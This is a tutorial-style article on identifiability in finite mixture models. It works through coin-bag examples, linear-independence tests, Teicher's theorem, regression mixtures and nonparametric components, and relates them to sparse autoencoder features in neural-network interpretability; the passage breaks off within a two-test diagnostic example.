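# Identifiability in finite mixture models, and how to read features that depend on concepts by chance

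## What it means to recover a mixture from data

A finite mixture is the distribution of a population that contains a few hidden groups. Every observation comes from one of the groups, but the observer does not see which. Statisticians have used such models for more than 150 years, sometimes to split a population into the kinds it contains and sometimes only to describe a lopsided histogram. The basic question, called identifiability, is whether the pooled data determine the groups. It has recently come up in the study of neural networks, where researchers try to recover human-readable concepts from long lists of internal numbers. There too, more than one account of the hidden concepts may fit the numbers they produce.

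The founding example dates from 1893, when the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that the ratio of forehead to body length in female shore crabs had an asymmetric histogram and speculated that the population was diverging into two. A year later, the statistician Karl Pearson fitted a sum of two normal curves to Weldon's data (Green, 2018, *Introduction to finite mixtures*). He chose the five unknown numbers (two means, two spreads and the share of one group) so that the averages of the powers of the measurement in the model matched those in the data.

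In symbols, a mixture of k groups has the distribution

p(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x).

Each component fⱼ is the distribution of the observations with hidden label j. Each mixing weight wⱼ is the probability of that label, so the weights are never negative and sum to one. We can generate an observation from the mixture by drawing a label according to the weights, drawing the observation from that label's component, and discarding the label.

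The components of a mixture don't always appear as separate peaks. Green plots a mixture of three normal curves, with means 2, 3 and 3.4, that has a single peak. Components also may not correspond to anything real, since an analyst may use a mixture purely as a flexible curve. Green warns that the recipe can lead people to ask which group an observation came from even when there are no groups.

### Identifiability and a bag of coins

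With an unlimited sample, an observer would know the distribution p of the observed data exactly. A mixture is identifiable if p determines its components and weights among the models under consideration, up to a stated harmless change such as renaming the labels. Two models that give the observed data the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

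In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) asks what one could know "from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have". This question comes before any choice of method, because without identifiability no estimator can converge to the truth as the sample grows. The answer depends on the type of data, as the example of a bag of coins shows.

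Half the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. Someone repeatedly draws a coin at random, tosses it once and puts it back. The probability of heads on each toss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a bag of fair coins, and for a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Even an endless record of these tosses can't distinguish the three bags, because the only useful information in it is the share of heads, which is the same for all three.

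The person now tosses each coin several times before putting it back. The table gives the probability that every toss of a drawn coin lands heads, for the original bag, the fair bag and a third bag with an awkward mix of coins.

| Bag | One toss | Two tosses | Three tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coins at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.260 |
| 64% at 0.275, 36% at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.276 |

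Two tosses per coin distinguish the fair bag from the other two, but telling those two apart takes a third toss. Counting unknowns suggests why. A bag with two types of coin has three unknowns (two biases and one weight), and m tosses per coin supply m numbers: the averages of the bias, its square, and so on up to its m-th power. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule. With k types of coin, the smallest sufficient number of tosses per coin is 2k − 1 if one assumes k, and 2k if one also wants to check that there are no more than k types.

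Assumptions can replace extra tosses. Someone who already knows that the bag holds a single type of coin can determine its bias from the one-toss record. Whether a bag is identifiable therefore depends on which other bags are considered possible.

### Harmless ambiguities

Even with three tosses per coin, there are many ways to write down the original bag. We can list the 0.2 coins or the 0.8 coins first, add a third type with bias 0.37 and weight zero, or split the 0.8 coins into two types, each with weight 0.25 and bias 0.8. None of these changes alters p, so if identifiability required a unique way to write down the mixture, no mixture would be identifiable.

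The usual remedy is to write the exceptions into the definition. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (Young, 2008) requires two mixtures with the same distribution to have the same number of components and, up to relabeling, the same weights and components. Within each mixture, every weight must be positive and no two components may be the same.

Green objects that the exceptions are a side effect of the notation. Suppose that the components belong to a known family and differ only in a parameter θ, which for a coin is its bias. Define the mixing distribution H as the distribution of θ, so that H places probability wⱼ on the value θⱼ. For the original bag, H puts one half on 0.2 and one half on 0.8. All the trivial ambiguities disappear when the target is H instead of a numbered list of parameters. Renaming the labels doesn't change H, because H has no first or second entry. A type with weight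 zero adds nothing to H, and two types at 0.8 with weight one quarter each add up to one half at 0.8.

The fair bag fares differently. Its H puts all the probability on 0.5, and with one toss per coin the observer cannot tell that H from the other one. So there is a simple test of whether an ambiguity matters: a harmless change leaves H as it was, and a damaging one swaps in a different H with the same p. (When the shapes of the components are unknown, the same reasoning works with H as a distribution over the components themselves.)

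Green quotes a different view from Rousseau and Mengersen, who regard empty and duplicate components as a much stronger failure of identifiability than label swaps. They studied the problems these components cause in large samples. Green leaves open whether those problems persist when one estimates H.

In practice, this problem is called label switching. A mixture of k components fits the data equally well under all k! numberings, so the component a program labels 1 may not match the one another program labels 1, or even the one it labeled 1 itself at an earlier step. Green advises asking only about properties of H, such as the weight of the component with the largest variance. A common alternative is to number the components by weight, but Young warns that this can bias the estimates when two weights are both near one half, as they are in the original bag of coins.

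### Activation vectors, concepts and learned features

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) use the example of an image classifier whose first ten layers turn a picture into such a vector. A single number in the vector seldom has a clear meaning, because it typically combines several properties that a person would keep apart. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the standard explanation, superposition, in which a language model encodes more properties than its activation vectors have coordinates, so the properties have to share coordinates.

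A concept is a hidden variable that, by assumption, helped to produce the activation vector. Whether a sentence is in French might be one. The most widely used tool for getting at concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector z into a much longer list c in which most entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild z from that list:

c = σ(Az + a),  ẑ = Dc + d.

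Here A and D are matrices, a and d are fixed offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each coordinate of c is a learned feature, and its value is how much of the corresponding column of D goes into the rebuilt vector ẑ. Training requires no concept labels. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, it balances keeping ẑ close to z against keeping few entries of c active.

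An early application to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found that the learned features were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Sparse autoencoders have since come into regular use. On their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe using groups of learned features in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. They also complain that many features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

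A learned feature is a coordinate of a fitted model, and a concept is something the researcher supposes to exist. Whether the two match is an identifiability question, and as with mixtures, some ambiguities are harmless and others are damaging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary, which is a harmless ambiguity like label renaming. But if two concepts always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, a problem similar to that of the one-toss bag. Squires and Ravikumar cite two studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned very different features.

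### Concepts that fix only the odds

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes deterministic mixing, Z = g(C), where the concepts C completely determine the activation vector Z. If the function g never maps two concept values to the same vector, one can in principle invert g to recover C from Z. Squires and Ravikumar also allow stochastic mixing, in which Z is drawn at random from a distribution K(· given C). The mixing kernel K assigns each concept value a distribution over activation vectors.

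Suppose the concept is rain and the observation is whether a neighbour is carrying an umbrella. If she carries one exactly when it rains, the mixing is deterministic, and we can tell whether it is raining by looking at her. The mixing is stochastic if she instead carries it on, say, 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. If it rains on 30% of days, she then has the umbrella on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of days. By Bayes' rule, seeing the umbrella raises the probability of rain from 30% to 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, and this updated probability is called the posterior. Squires and Ravikumar treat the posterior as the concept extractor in both settings. It puts all its probability on one answer under deterministic mixing with a reversible g, but usually not under stochastic mixing.

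A finite mixture is the special case where the concept has finitely many values. The concept's value is the hidden label, and the kernel gives the components. In the bag-of-coins example, the type of the drawn coin is the concept and the toss is the observation.

An observer who sees only the umbrella cannot even tell which kind of mixing produced the data. The neighbour carries an umbrella on 41% of days, but so would a neighbour who carried one exactly when it rained, in a town where it rains on 41% of days. In that town an umbrella always means rain, whereas in the first town it means rain two times in three. Squires and Ravikumar construct a small example of this kind, in which an exact model and a random model produce the same even split between two outcomes.

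### Three questions about recovery

"Recovering a concept" can mean three things, and people who study learned features do not always say which they have in mind.

Recovering a concept can mean learning how often it takes each value and what distribution over activation vectors goes with each value. In the umbrella story, these are the climate and the neighbour's habits. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data would determine them. When the components come from a known family, the answer depends on whether they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

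Even complete knowledge of the mixture may not settle the value of the concept on a single input, such as whether it rained on Tuesday. Three tosses per coin are enough to identify the original bag, but not always the type of a particular coin. Suppose a coin from the bag lands heads, heads, tails. A 0.8 coin does this with probability 0.128 and a 0.2 coin with probability 0.032, so the odds are four to one that the coin is of the 0.8 type. Only further tosses of the same coin would improve those odds, no matter how many other coins are drawn.

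Recovering a mixture from a finite sample can require more than identifiability, because a finite sample only approximates the distribution it came from. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, distinguish identifiability, which requires a unique answer, from estimability, which also requires a stable one. Stability means that a small error in the observed distribution causes only a small error in the answer. They prove that identifiability guarantees a procedure that gives the right answer from the exact distribution, but that the procedure's answer may change greatly when the distribution is slightly wrong.

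An identifiable mixture can still take a lot of data to recover. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, study a bag with two types of coin and locate the difficulty in telling apart two situations, one in which the types have nearly equal biases and one in which one type is very rare. A calculation with three tosses per coin illustrates the scale. In the original bag, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, all three tosses match on 52% of coins, against 25% for fair coins, and a few dozen coins will normally reveal the difference. If the biases are 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the bag is just as identifiable, but the tosses match on 25.03% of coins, and it takes about eight million coins for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

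## Checking whether a known family of components is identifiable

Pearson settled on normal curves before he fitted anything to the crab data. Most analysts still work this way: they choose a family of components, such as the normal or the Poisson distributions, and leave the parameters and weights to the data. Once they have chosen the family, identifiability is a problem in pure mathematics that needs no observations at all. (Components of unknown shape call for different tools.)

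### Linear independence

In 1968 Yakowitz and Spragins found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. As Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, restates it, the finite mixtures from a family are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent. That is, for any finite selection of different members f₁, …, fₙ, the equation

a₁f₁(x) + a₂f₂(x) + … + aₙfₙ(x) = 0 for every x

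holds only when all the coefficients a₁, …, aₙ are zero. Unlike mixing weights, the coefficients may be negative.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that the family is linearly independent and that two finite mixtures from it have the same distribution. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives zero everywhere. In this difference, each component's coefficient is its weight in the first mixture minus its weight in the second, where a missing component has weight zero. Because the family is linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero, so the two mixtures have the same components with the same weights.

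If the family is not linearly independent, the equation holds with some nonzero coefficients. Each component has total probability one, so integrating the equation over x gives a₁ + … + aₙ = 0. The positive coefficients therefore sum to some A, and the negative ones to −A. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing everything by A gives a proper mixture on each side, with positive weights that sum to one. No component appears on both sides, so these are two different mixtures with the same distribution.

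The uniform distributions give the simplest failure. The uniform density on (0, 1) has height 1, and those on (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) have height 2, so

U(0, 1) = ½ U(0, 1/2) + ½ U(1/2, 1).

A flat histogram on (0, 1) could come from one component, two equal components side by side, or a thousand, since one can keep dividing the interval. Even the number of components is therefore not identifiable here.

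For a fixed list of candidate components, Tallis and Chesson (1982), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, turn the test into a calculation. Multiply the distribution functions of each pair of candidates, integrate the product, and arrange the results in a square matrix. The determinant is zero exactly when the candidates are linearly dependent. The same check works with densities, for which the three uniforms give

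| | U(0, 1) | U(0, 1/2) | U(1/2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U(0, 1/2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| U(1/2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The determinant is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Without U(0, 1) it would be 4, so an analyst who knew that the only possible groups were the two half-intervals could recover their weights. A zero determinant for one list shows that the whole family is not identifiable. Proving that a family with a continuous parameter is identifiable requires an argument that covers every such list at once, because there are infinitely many.

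### Removing one component at a time

Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved an identifiability theorem that covers the normal and gamma families, and Setiawaty, in *A Survey on the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, writes out the details. The argument replaces each component with a transform, a function φ(t) that determines the component. The transform of a mixture is the sum of its components' transforms, weighted as in the mixture. The theorem requires an ordering of the family such that, whenever component 1 comes before component 2, φ₂ exists wherever φ₁ does and the ratio φ₂(t)/φ₁(t) goes to zero as t approaches some point t₁. That point may depend on component 1 but not on component 2.

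Given such an ordering, we can compare two finite mixtures that have the same distribution, starting with the component that comes first among all those in either mixture. If we divide both mixtures' transforms by this component's transform and let t approach t₁, every other term vanishes, leaving only this component's weight on each side. The two weights are therefore equal, so the component must appear in both mixtures. We then subtract it from both and repeat until no components are left.

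For normal distributions, a convenient transform is the Laplace transform, the average of e^(−tx). A normal component with mean μ and variance σ² has

φ(t) = exp(σ²t²/2 − μt).

When t is large, the t² term outweighs the other one. So we place components with larger variances first, and among components with equal variances we place smaller means first. The ratio for two components is

φ₂(t)/φ₁(t) = exp((σ₂² − σ₁²)t²/2 − (μ₂ − μ₁)t),

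which goes to zero as t → ∞ if σ₁² > σ₂², and also if the variances are equal and μ₁ < μ₂. This proves that finite mixtures of normals are identifiable, with any means, any variances and any number of components.

Take a mixture with weight 0.3 on a normal with mean 0 and variance 4, weight 0.5 on one with mean 1 and variance 1, and weight 0.2 on one with mean 3 and variance 1. Its transform is

0.3 exp(2t²) + 0.5 exp(t²/2 − t) + 0.2 exp(t²/2 − 3t).

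Dividing the transform by exp(2t²) and letting t grow leaves 0.3, the weight of the widest component. After we subtract that component and divide by exp(t²/2 − t), we have 0.5 + 0.2 exp(−2t), which approaches the second weight, 0.5, and is already 0.5005 at t = 3. The last component has the remaining 0.2. This works because we know the transform exactly. When t is large, the transform depends almost entirely on the extreme left tail of the distribution, where a sample has hardly any observations, so the method in this proof is poorly suited to estimation.

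Other families need a different order or a different limit. If we average e^(tx) instead, a Poisson component with mean θ has the transform exp(θ(eᵗ − 1)), and larger means come first. A gamma component with rate θ and shape α has the Laplace transform (1 + t/θ)^(−α), which exists only for t > −θ and goes to infinity as t approaches −θ. Components with smaller rates come first, because their transforms go to infinity while those of the others are still finite. If two rates are equal, the component with the larger shape comes first. Exponential distributions are gammas with α = 1, so they pass the check too.

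Teicher's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find an ordering of this kind doesn't show whether a family is identifiable. A dependent family, such as the uniforms, can't have one.

### Higher dimensions and other shapes

Yakowitz and Spragins extended the result for normals to several dimensions, which matters for activation vectors because a concept with finitely many values and normal noise produces a mixture of this kind. Setiawaty's version of the proof projects the components onto a line. Each projection is a univariate normal whose mean and variance depend on the line's direction. Two different components can have the same projection onto some lines, but for any finite set of different components there is a line onto which all their projections differ. If the original components were linearly dependent, their projections onto this line would be too, and Teicher's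 result for univariate normals rules that out.

The check is even easier when the components differ only by a shift. Yakowitz lists the shifted copies of any one-dimensional distribution as an identifiable family, whatever the distribution's shape. So uniform distributions of a single known width are identifiable, and the half-interval example depends on letting the width vary.

Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting, in *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*, treat a much larger class. A distribution is elliptical if its density is constant on ellipses (or their higher-dimensional versions) around a center. Examples are the multivariate normal and the multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails controlled by a shape parameter, the degrees of freedom. Analysts use mixtures of t distributions to keep outliers from distorting their clusters. Holzmann and colleagues prove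 that finite mixtures of t distributions are identifiable even if the components differ in center, spread and degrees of freedom. Their main argument again reduces the problem to one dimension and orders the components by how fast a transform decays, this time the Fourier transform. The same argument shows that finite mixtures of symmetric stable laws are identifiable.

When the transform has no convenient formula, one can compare the tails of the densities directly. Another condition covers densities that have a sharp point at the center and are smooth everywhere else, such as the Laplace distribution. Roughly, a sharp point at one place in the mixture cannot come from components centered elsewhere.

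Triangular densities have a sharp point at the center as well, but they also have corners at both ends, and the corners can cancel. Write T(μ, a) for the triangular density centered at μ that reaches zero at μ − a and μ + a. Then Holzmann and colleagues show that

T(0, 1) = 4/9 T(1/3, 2/3) + 4/9 T(−1/3, 2/3) + 1/9 T(0, 1/3).

For example, at x = 0 the left side is 1. On the right, the two wide triangles contribute 4/9 × 0.75 each and the narrow one contributes 1/9 × 3, for a total of 1. Data therefore cannot distinguish one triangular group from these three.

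Smooth families need a proof of identifiability too, even if the uniform and the triangular are unusual in failing. According to Holzmann and colleagues, the common understanding is roughly that continuous densities with varying centers and spreads are identifiable, and people often assume this where no proof exists. Their theorems support this assumption for many elliptical families but leave open exactly which densities are exceptions. Even among their own examples, the theorem for the generalized hyperbolic secant distribution covers only components with a common shape parameter.

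The linear independence test also applies to models that do not look like mixtures at first. A system that switches among K hidden states over T time steps has Kᵀ possible histories of states. Each history gives the observed path its own distribution, so the model is a finite mixture with Kᵀ components. With three states and ten steps, there are 59,049. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, prove that such a model is identifiable when each step is normal, given the previous position, with a mean and covariance that depend on that position through analytic functions (functions that equal their own power series). Different states must have different functions. They show that the distributions of two-step paths are linearly independent and then extend the result one step at a time, which avoids handling all Kᵀ components directly.

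### Coins have too few outcomes

The bag of coins fails the test because there are too few possible outcomes. If we toss a coin m times, the number of heads has m + 1 possible values, so each component is a list of m + 1 probabilities. At most m + 1 such lists can be linearly independent, but a coin's bias can take infinitely many values. Tallis and Chesson state the general result that when an observation has n possible outcomes, mixtures from a family of more than n components are never identifiable. Without a limit on the number of coin types, no finite number of tosses per coin makes the mixtures identifiable.

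If each mixture has at most k types, two mixtures involve at most 2k different biases between them, so the subtraction argument requires only that every set of 2k components be linearly independent. For coins, any m + 1 different biases give linearly independent lists. The argument therefore works if 2k ≤ m + 1, which gives the earlier rule of at least 2k − 1 tosses per coin.

Fewer than 2k − 1 tosses are never enough. With m tosses, the distributions of heads for any m + 2 biases satisfy a linear relation whose coefficients alternate in sign when the biases are sorted by size. Moving the negative terms to the other side splits the biases as evenly as possible between two bags with the same distribution of heads. When m is below 2k − 1, each bag has at most k types, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, as Grün and Leisch (2007) state in *Finite Mixtures of Generalized Linear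 Regression Models*.

Here is a failure with two types and two tosses. One bag has equal numbers of coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7. In the other, 80% of the coins have bias 0.4 and 20% have bias 0.9. (In sorted order the four biases do alternate between the bags.) The average bias is 0.5 in both bags:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

The average squared bias is also the same:

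0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.29.

With two tosses per coin, both bags give two heads 29% of the time, one head 42% of the time and no heads 29% of the time. An analyst who assumed two types would have no way to choose between a population divided down the middle and one with a small, strongly biased minority. The average cubes differ, however, at 0.185 and 0.197, and so a third toss separates the bags:

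| Heads in three tosses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.185 |
| 80% at 0.4, 20% at 0.9 | 0.173 | 0.351 | 0.279 | 0.197 |

Even without a limit on the number of types, the tosses give some information about the biases. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, note that m tosses per coin identify only the first m moments (averages of powers) of the biases. They also show that the distribution of the share of heads per coin approaches the distribution of the biases as m grows. The average gap between the two distribution functions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, whatever the bag contains. With many tosses per coin, it is therefore possible to come close to the true distribution of the biases even though the model is not identifiable.

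### Why the mixture has to be finite

Linear independence concerns only finite sums, so a family that passes this test may still not be identifiable if the mixing distribution H can spread its probability over infinitely many parameter values.

Mixtures of normals are not identifiable if both the mean and the variance can vary and a mixture can have a continuum of components. Suppose a mean μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is then drawn from a normal with mean μ and variance 1. The resulting distribution of x is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. That distribution is also a member of the family, so it is a mixture with one component. No sample could therefore show whether the data came from a single group or a continuum of groups.

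This does not contradict Teicher's theorem, because no finite mixture of normals with variance 1 is exactly a normal with variance 2. But a mixture of a thousand of them with closely spaced means can come extremely close.

People sometimes leave out the word "finite" when citing Teicher's result. Noel and Schiltz, in *Identifiability of Finite Mixture Models with underlying Normal Distribution*, credit Teicher with proving that "the class of all mixtures of one-dimensional normal distributions is identifiable." Teicher begins his own abstract by pointing out that this is not true in general. The omission doesn't affect Noel and Schiltz's paper, which uses only finite mixtures, but a reader who took the statement literally could apply it to a model with a continuous H.

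Holding one parameter fixed can restore identifiability. If every normal component has the same known variance and only the mean varies, H is identifiable even when it is continuous. Tallis and Chesson show that mixtures of shifted copies of a single distribution are identifiable if that distribution's Fourier transform is not zero throughout any interval. In the normal case, the transform of the data distribution is the transform of H multiplied by a known function that is never zero. Dividing by that function gives the transform of H, which determines H.

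Arbitrary mixtures of Poisson distributions are identifiable too. Teicher (1961), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, proved this for a class of one-parameter families that includes the Poisson, in which adding two independent variables gives another member of the family whose parameter is the sum of theirs. Sapatinas (1995), in *Identifiability of Mixtures of Power-Series Distributions and Related Characterizations*, has an argument that makes the contrast with coins easy to see. The probability of observing the count x is

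p(x) = ∫ e^(−θ) θˣ/x! dH(θ).

Multiplying p(x) by x! and dividing by p(0) gives the average of θˣ under a reweighted version of H, in which each value θ is weighted in proportion to e^(−θ). Since x can be any whole number, the probabilities p(x) determine all the moments of this reweighted distribution, whereas m tosses of a coin determine only the first m moments of the biases. Not every distribution is determined by its moments, but the factor e^(−θ) keeps these moments from growing too fast, so by a classical theorem of Carleman they determine the reweighted distribution. Undoing the reweighting gives H. The same method works for the negative binomial distribution with a varying success probability.

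Mixtures with a countably infinite list of components lie between finite and arbitrary mixtures. Tallis and Chesson extend the test to them by requiring that an infinite sum of components with absolutely summable coefficients be zero only if every coefficient is zero. This is harder to check, partly because Teicher's proof starts by removing the first component, and an infinite list may not have one. For example, if the components are ordered from largest variance to smallest and the variances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, no component comes first because no variance is the largest. Yang and Wu, in *A new sufficient condition for identifiability of countably infinite mixtures*, address this problem using well-ordered sets, in which every nonempty subset has a first element. They apply their condition to normal, gamma and Cauchy distributions, among others.

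### Regression adds conditions

In many applications the groups differ in how an outcome y responds to a measured quantity x, called a covariate. Each group might follow its own straight line, with normal scatter around it. At any one value of x, the outcomes then form a finite mixture of normals, which is identifiable, but the regression model as a whole may not be. Hennig (2000) showed this with counterexamples in *Identifiablity of Models for Clusterwise Linear Regression*. Researchers had long believed that identifiability carried over to the regression model, and Noel and Schiltz point to a 1988 paper by DeSarbo and Cron that makes the claim explicitly.

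Grün and Leisch give a small example of the problem. There are two equally large groups, each person contributes one measurement, and x is either 0 or 1. At x = 0 the group means are 1 and 2, and at x = 1 they are −1 and 4. Because normal mixtures are identifiable, unlimited data would reveal all four means. But they would not reveal which mean at x = 0 belongs with which mean at x = 1. The lines could be

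y = 2 + 2x and y = 1 − 2x,

or they could be

y = 2 − 3x and y = 1 + 3x.

The group that starts higher rises in the first version and falls in the second, while the other group does the opposite. The two versions therefore imply opposite effects of x on each group.

Any of three changes would make the lines in the example identifiable. The first is to make the groups unequal, say 60% and 40%, so that the means can be matched by their weights. The second is to measure each person at both values of x. The third is to add another value of x. Any alternative line must pass through one of the two true means at each value, so with three values it shares at least two points with one of the true lines and must be that line. By the same reasoning, k lines are identifiable if x takes at least k + 1 different values.

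With several covariates, counting values is not enough. Hennig's condition requires that it take more than k hyperplanes (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional versions) to cover all the covariate points. Grün and Leisch warn that this is hard to check in practice because the computation is NP-hard. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The risk of non-identifiability is greatest with categorical covariates such as gender or treatment group, which may have only two values and may never change for a given person.

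Grün and Leisch simulated this example in an earlier paper, *Bootstrapping Finite Mixture Models* (2004). They generated 1,000 samples of 100 observations and fitted the model to each one ten times from different starting points. The first pair of lines came out in 49% of the runs and the second in 46%. But the ten runs on a given sample usually agreed, and both solutions appeared in only 6% of the samples. An analyst who refitted the model to the same data would probably see a stable answer and trust it. Resampling the data before each fit revealed the second solution.

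They also tried groups of unequal size, which make the model identifiable. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, 20% of runs still produced the wrong pair of lines. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 1% did.

Measuring each person repeatedly helps only if the curves are simple enough. In the model that Noel and Schiltz study, everyone is measured at the same T times, and each group follows a polynomial whose degree has to be below T. In their simulations with two groups and two times, the estimates for straight lines clustered around the true values, while those for parabolas scattered widely because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

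Regression can also make a family identifiable when it would not be by itself. Suppose y is either 0 or 1, and in group j the probability of a 1 is σ(x·βⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and βⱼ is a list of coefficients, one for each covariate. At a single value of x, we can learn only the average probability, as with the bag of coins when each coin is tossed once. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (Li, Zhang and Bing, 2026) proves that the way this average changes with x determines the whole mixture under three conditions. First, the true mixture must have finitely many groups. Second, no group may have coefficients that are all zero, and no two groups may have exactly opposite coefficients. Third, the covariates must vary continuously, with a density that stays above some positive number on a ball around zero. The competing mixtures need not be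 finite, as long as their coefficients are bounded.

Opposite coefficients are excluded because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. If half the population has coefficients β and the other half −β, the probability of a 1 is exactly 1/2 at every x, as it would be if all the coefficients were zero. The model can describe human raters who choose between two responses from a language model, with β representing a rater's tastes. Two equal groups of raters with exactly opposite tastes would then produce the same data as raters who choose at random. Two judgments from each rater would distinguish these cases, as a second toss did for the bag of fair coins.

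Unequal groups do not help this time. Weights of 0.6 on β and 0.4 on −β give the probability

0.6σ(x·β) + 0.4(1 − σ(x·β)) = 0.2σ(x·β) + 0.8 × 0.5,

which is also what we get from weight 0.2 on β and weight 0.8 on zero coefficients. Both descriptions break the conditions of the theorem, so no mixture that meets them can share this distribution. Unlimited data would at least show that something was wrong.

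Li and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones, including a 2021 theorem of Auder and coauthors that requires the coefficient lists to be linearly independent. That requirement limits the number of groups to at most the number of covariates, and the new result removes this limit.

### Carrying out the check

For a new model, one can work through the following steps.

1. Write down the family, which parameters may differ between components, the largest number of components allowed, and how many measurements share each hidden label.
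2. If a measurement has only finitely many possible outcomes, count them. A family with more members than outcomes fails unless there is a limit k on the number of components. With a limit, it is enough that any 2k members are linearly independent.
3. Look for a component that is itself a mixture of other members, as with the uniform and the triangular. One example settles the matter.
4. If none turns up, try to order the components by the tails of their densities or by the growth of a transform, and apply Teicher's argument.
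5. If the mixing distribution may be continuous, look for a separate proof. A result for finite mixtures does not carry over.
6. If there are covariates, check that they determine which components belong together at different values, and look for symmetries like the one between β and −β.

The table applies these steps to the families above and to one more from *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures for Directional Data* (Kent, 1983), which considers measurements of direction.

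| Family | What may differ between components | Are finite mixtures identifiable? | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in any dimension | Mean and variance (or covariance) | Yes | Arbitrary mixtures fail, but pass if the variance is known and common to all components |
| Gamma | Rate and shape | Yes | Arbitrary mixtures fail |
| Poisson | Mean | Yes | Arbitrary mixtures pass too |
| Negative binomial | Success probability | Yes | Arbitrary mixtures pass too |
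| Multivariate t | Center, spread, degrees of freedom | Yes | |
| Shifted copies of one distribution | Location | Yes | Includes uniforms of one known width |
| Directional distributions | Depends on the family | Yes, for a wide class | |
| Uniform | Both endpoints | No | An interval splits into smaller ones |
| Triangular | Center and width | No | One triangle can equal a mixture of three |
| Binomial, m tosses | Bias | Only if m ≥ 2k − 1 | Fails for every m if k has no limit |
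| Straight lines with normal scatter | Intercept, slope, variance | Yes, if x takes at least k + 1 values | Unequal weights or repeated measurements can also be enough |
| Logistic regression | Coefficients | Yes, without zero or opposite coefficients | Covariates must vary continuously around zero |

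## Recovering components of unknown shape

Every check so far began with a known family of components. If the components can have any shape, we can learn almost nothing about them from a single measurement. We can cut any histogram in two at any point, as we did with the uniform distribution, and treat the parts as components. Moving the cut gives a different mixture with the same distribution. Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* that this works for any division of the possible outcomes into k pieces, so knowing the number of components doesn't help.

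Even with artificial cuts banned, the data may not determine the components. Suppose the data form three normal bumps of equal weight, each with standard deviation 1, centered at 0, 5 and 20. The analyst knows that there are two components with thin tails. Any one of the bumps could be one component and the other two together could be the second, so there are three possible mixtures. Aragam and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a large distance between the component means doesn't solve the problem. Moving the third bump farther to the right increases the distance between the means in all three mixtures, and all three remain valid.

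When no parametric family is assumed for the components, something else has to make them identifiable. *Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces* (2026) lists what researchers have used: groups of observations that share a label, measurements that are independent given the label, symmetric components, and components that are far apart. Most of these require richer data, and the rest require strong assumptions about the components.

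### Why two measurements do not suffice

For some diseases there is no definitive test, or none that a clinic can afford. Doctors may still want to know how accurate the available tests are. Hall and Zhou (2003), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture*, treat the patients as a mixture of sick and healthy people, and assume that the results of different tests are independent within each group. With two tests, the joint distribution of the results is

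f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = w a₁(x₁)a₂(x₂) + (1 − w) b₁(x₁)b₂(x₂),

where w is the share of sick patients, aⱼ is the distribution of test j among the sick and bⱼ is its distribution among the healthy.

Here are two explanations of the same results, for tests that come out positive or negative.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are sick | 30% | 40% |
| Sick patients positive on test 1 | 90% | 76% |
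| Sick patients positive on test 2 | 80% | 74% |
| Healthy patients positive on test 1 | 10% | 6% |
| Healthy patients positive on test 2 | 20% | 14% |

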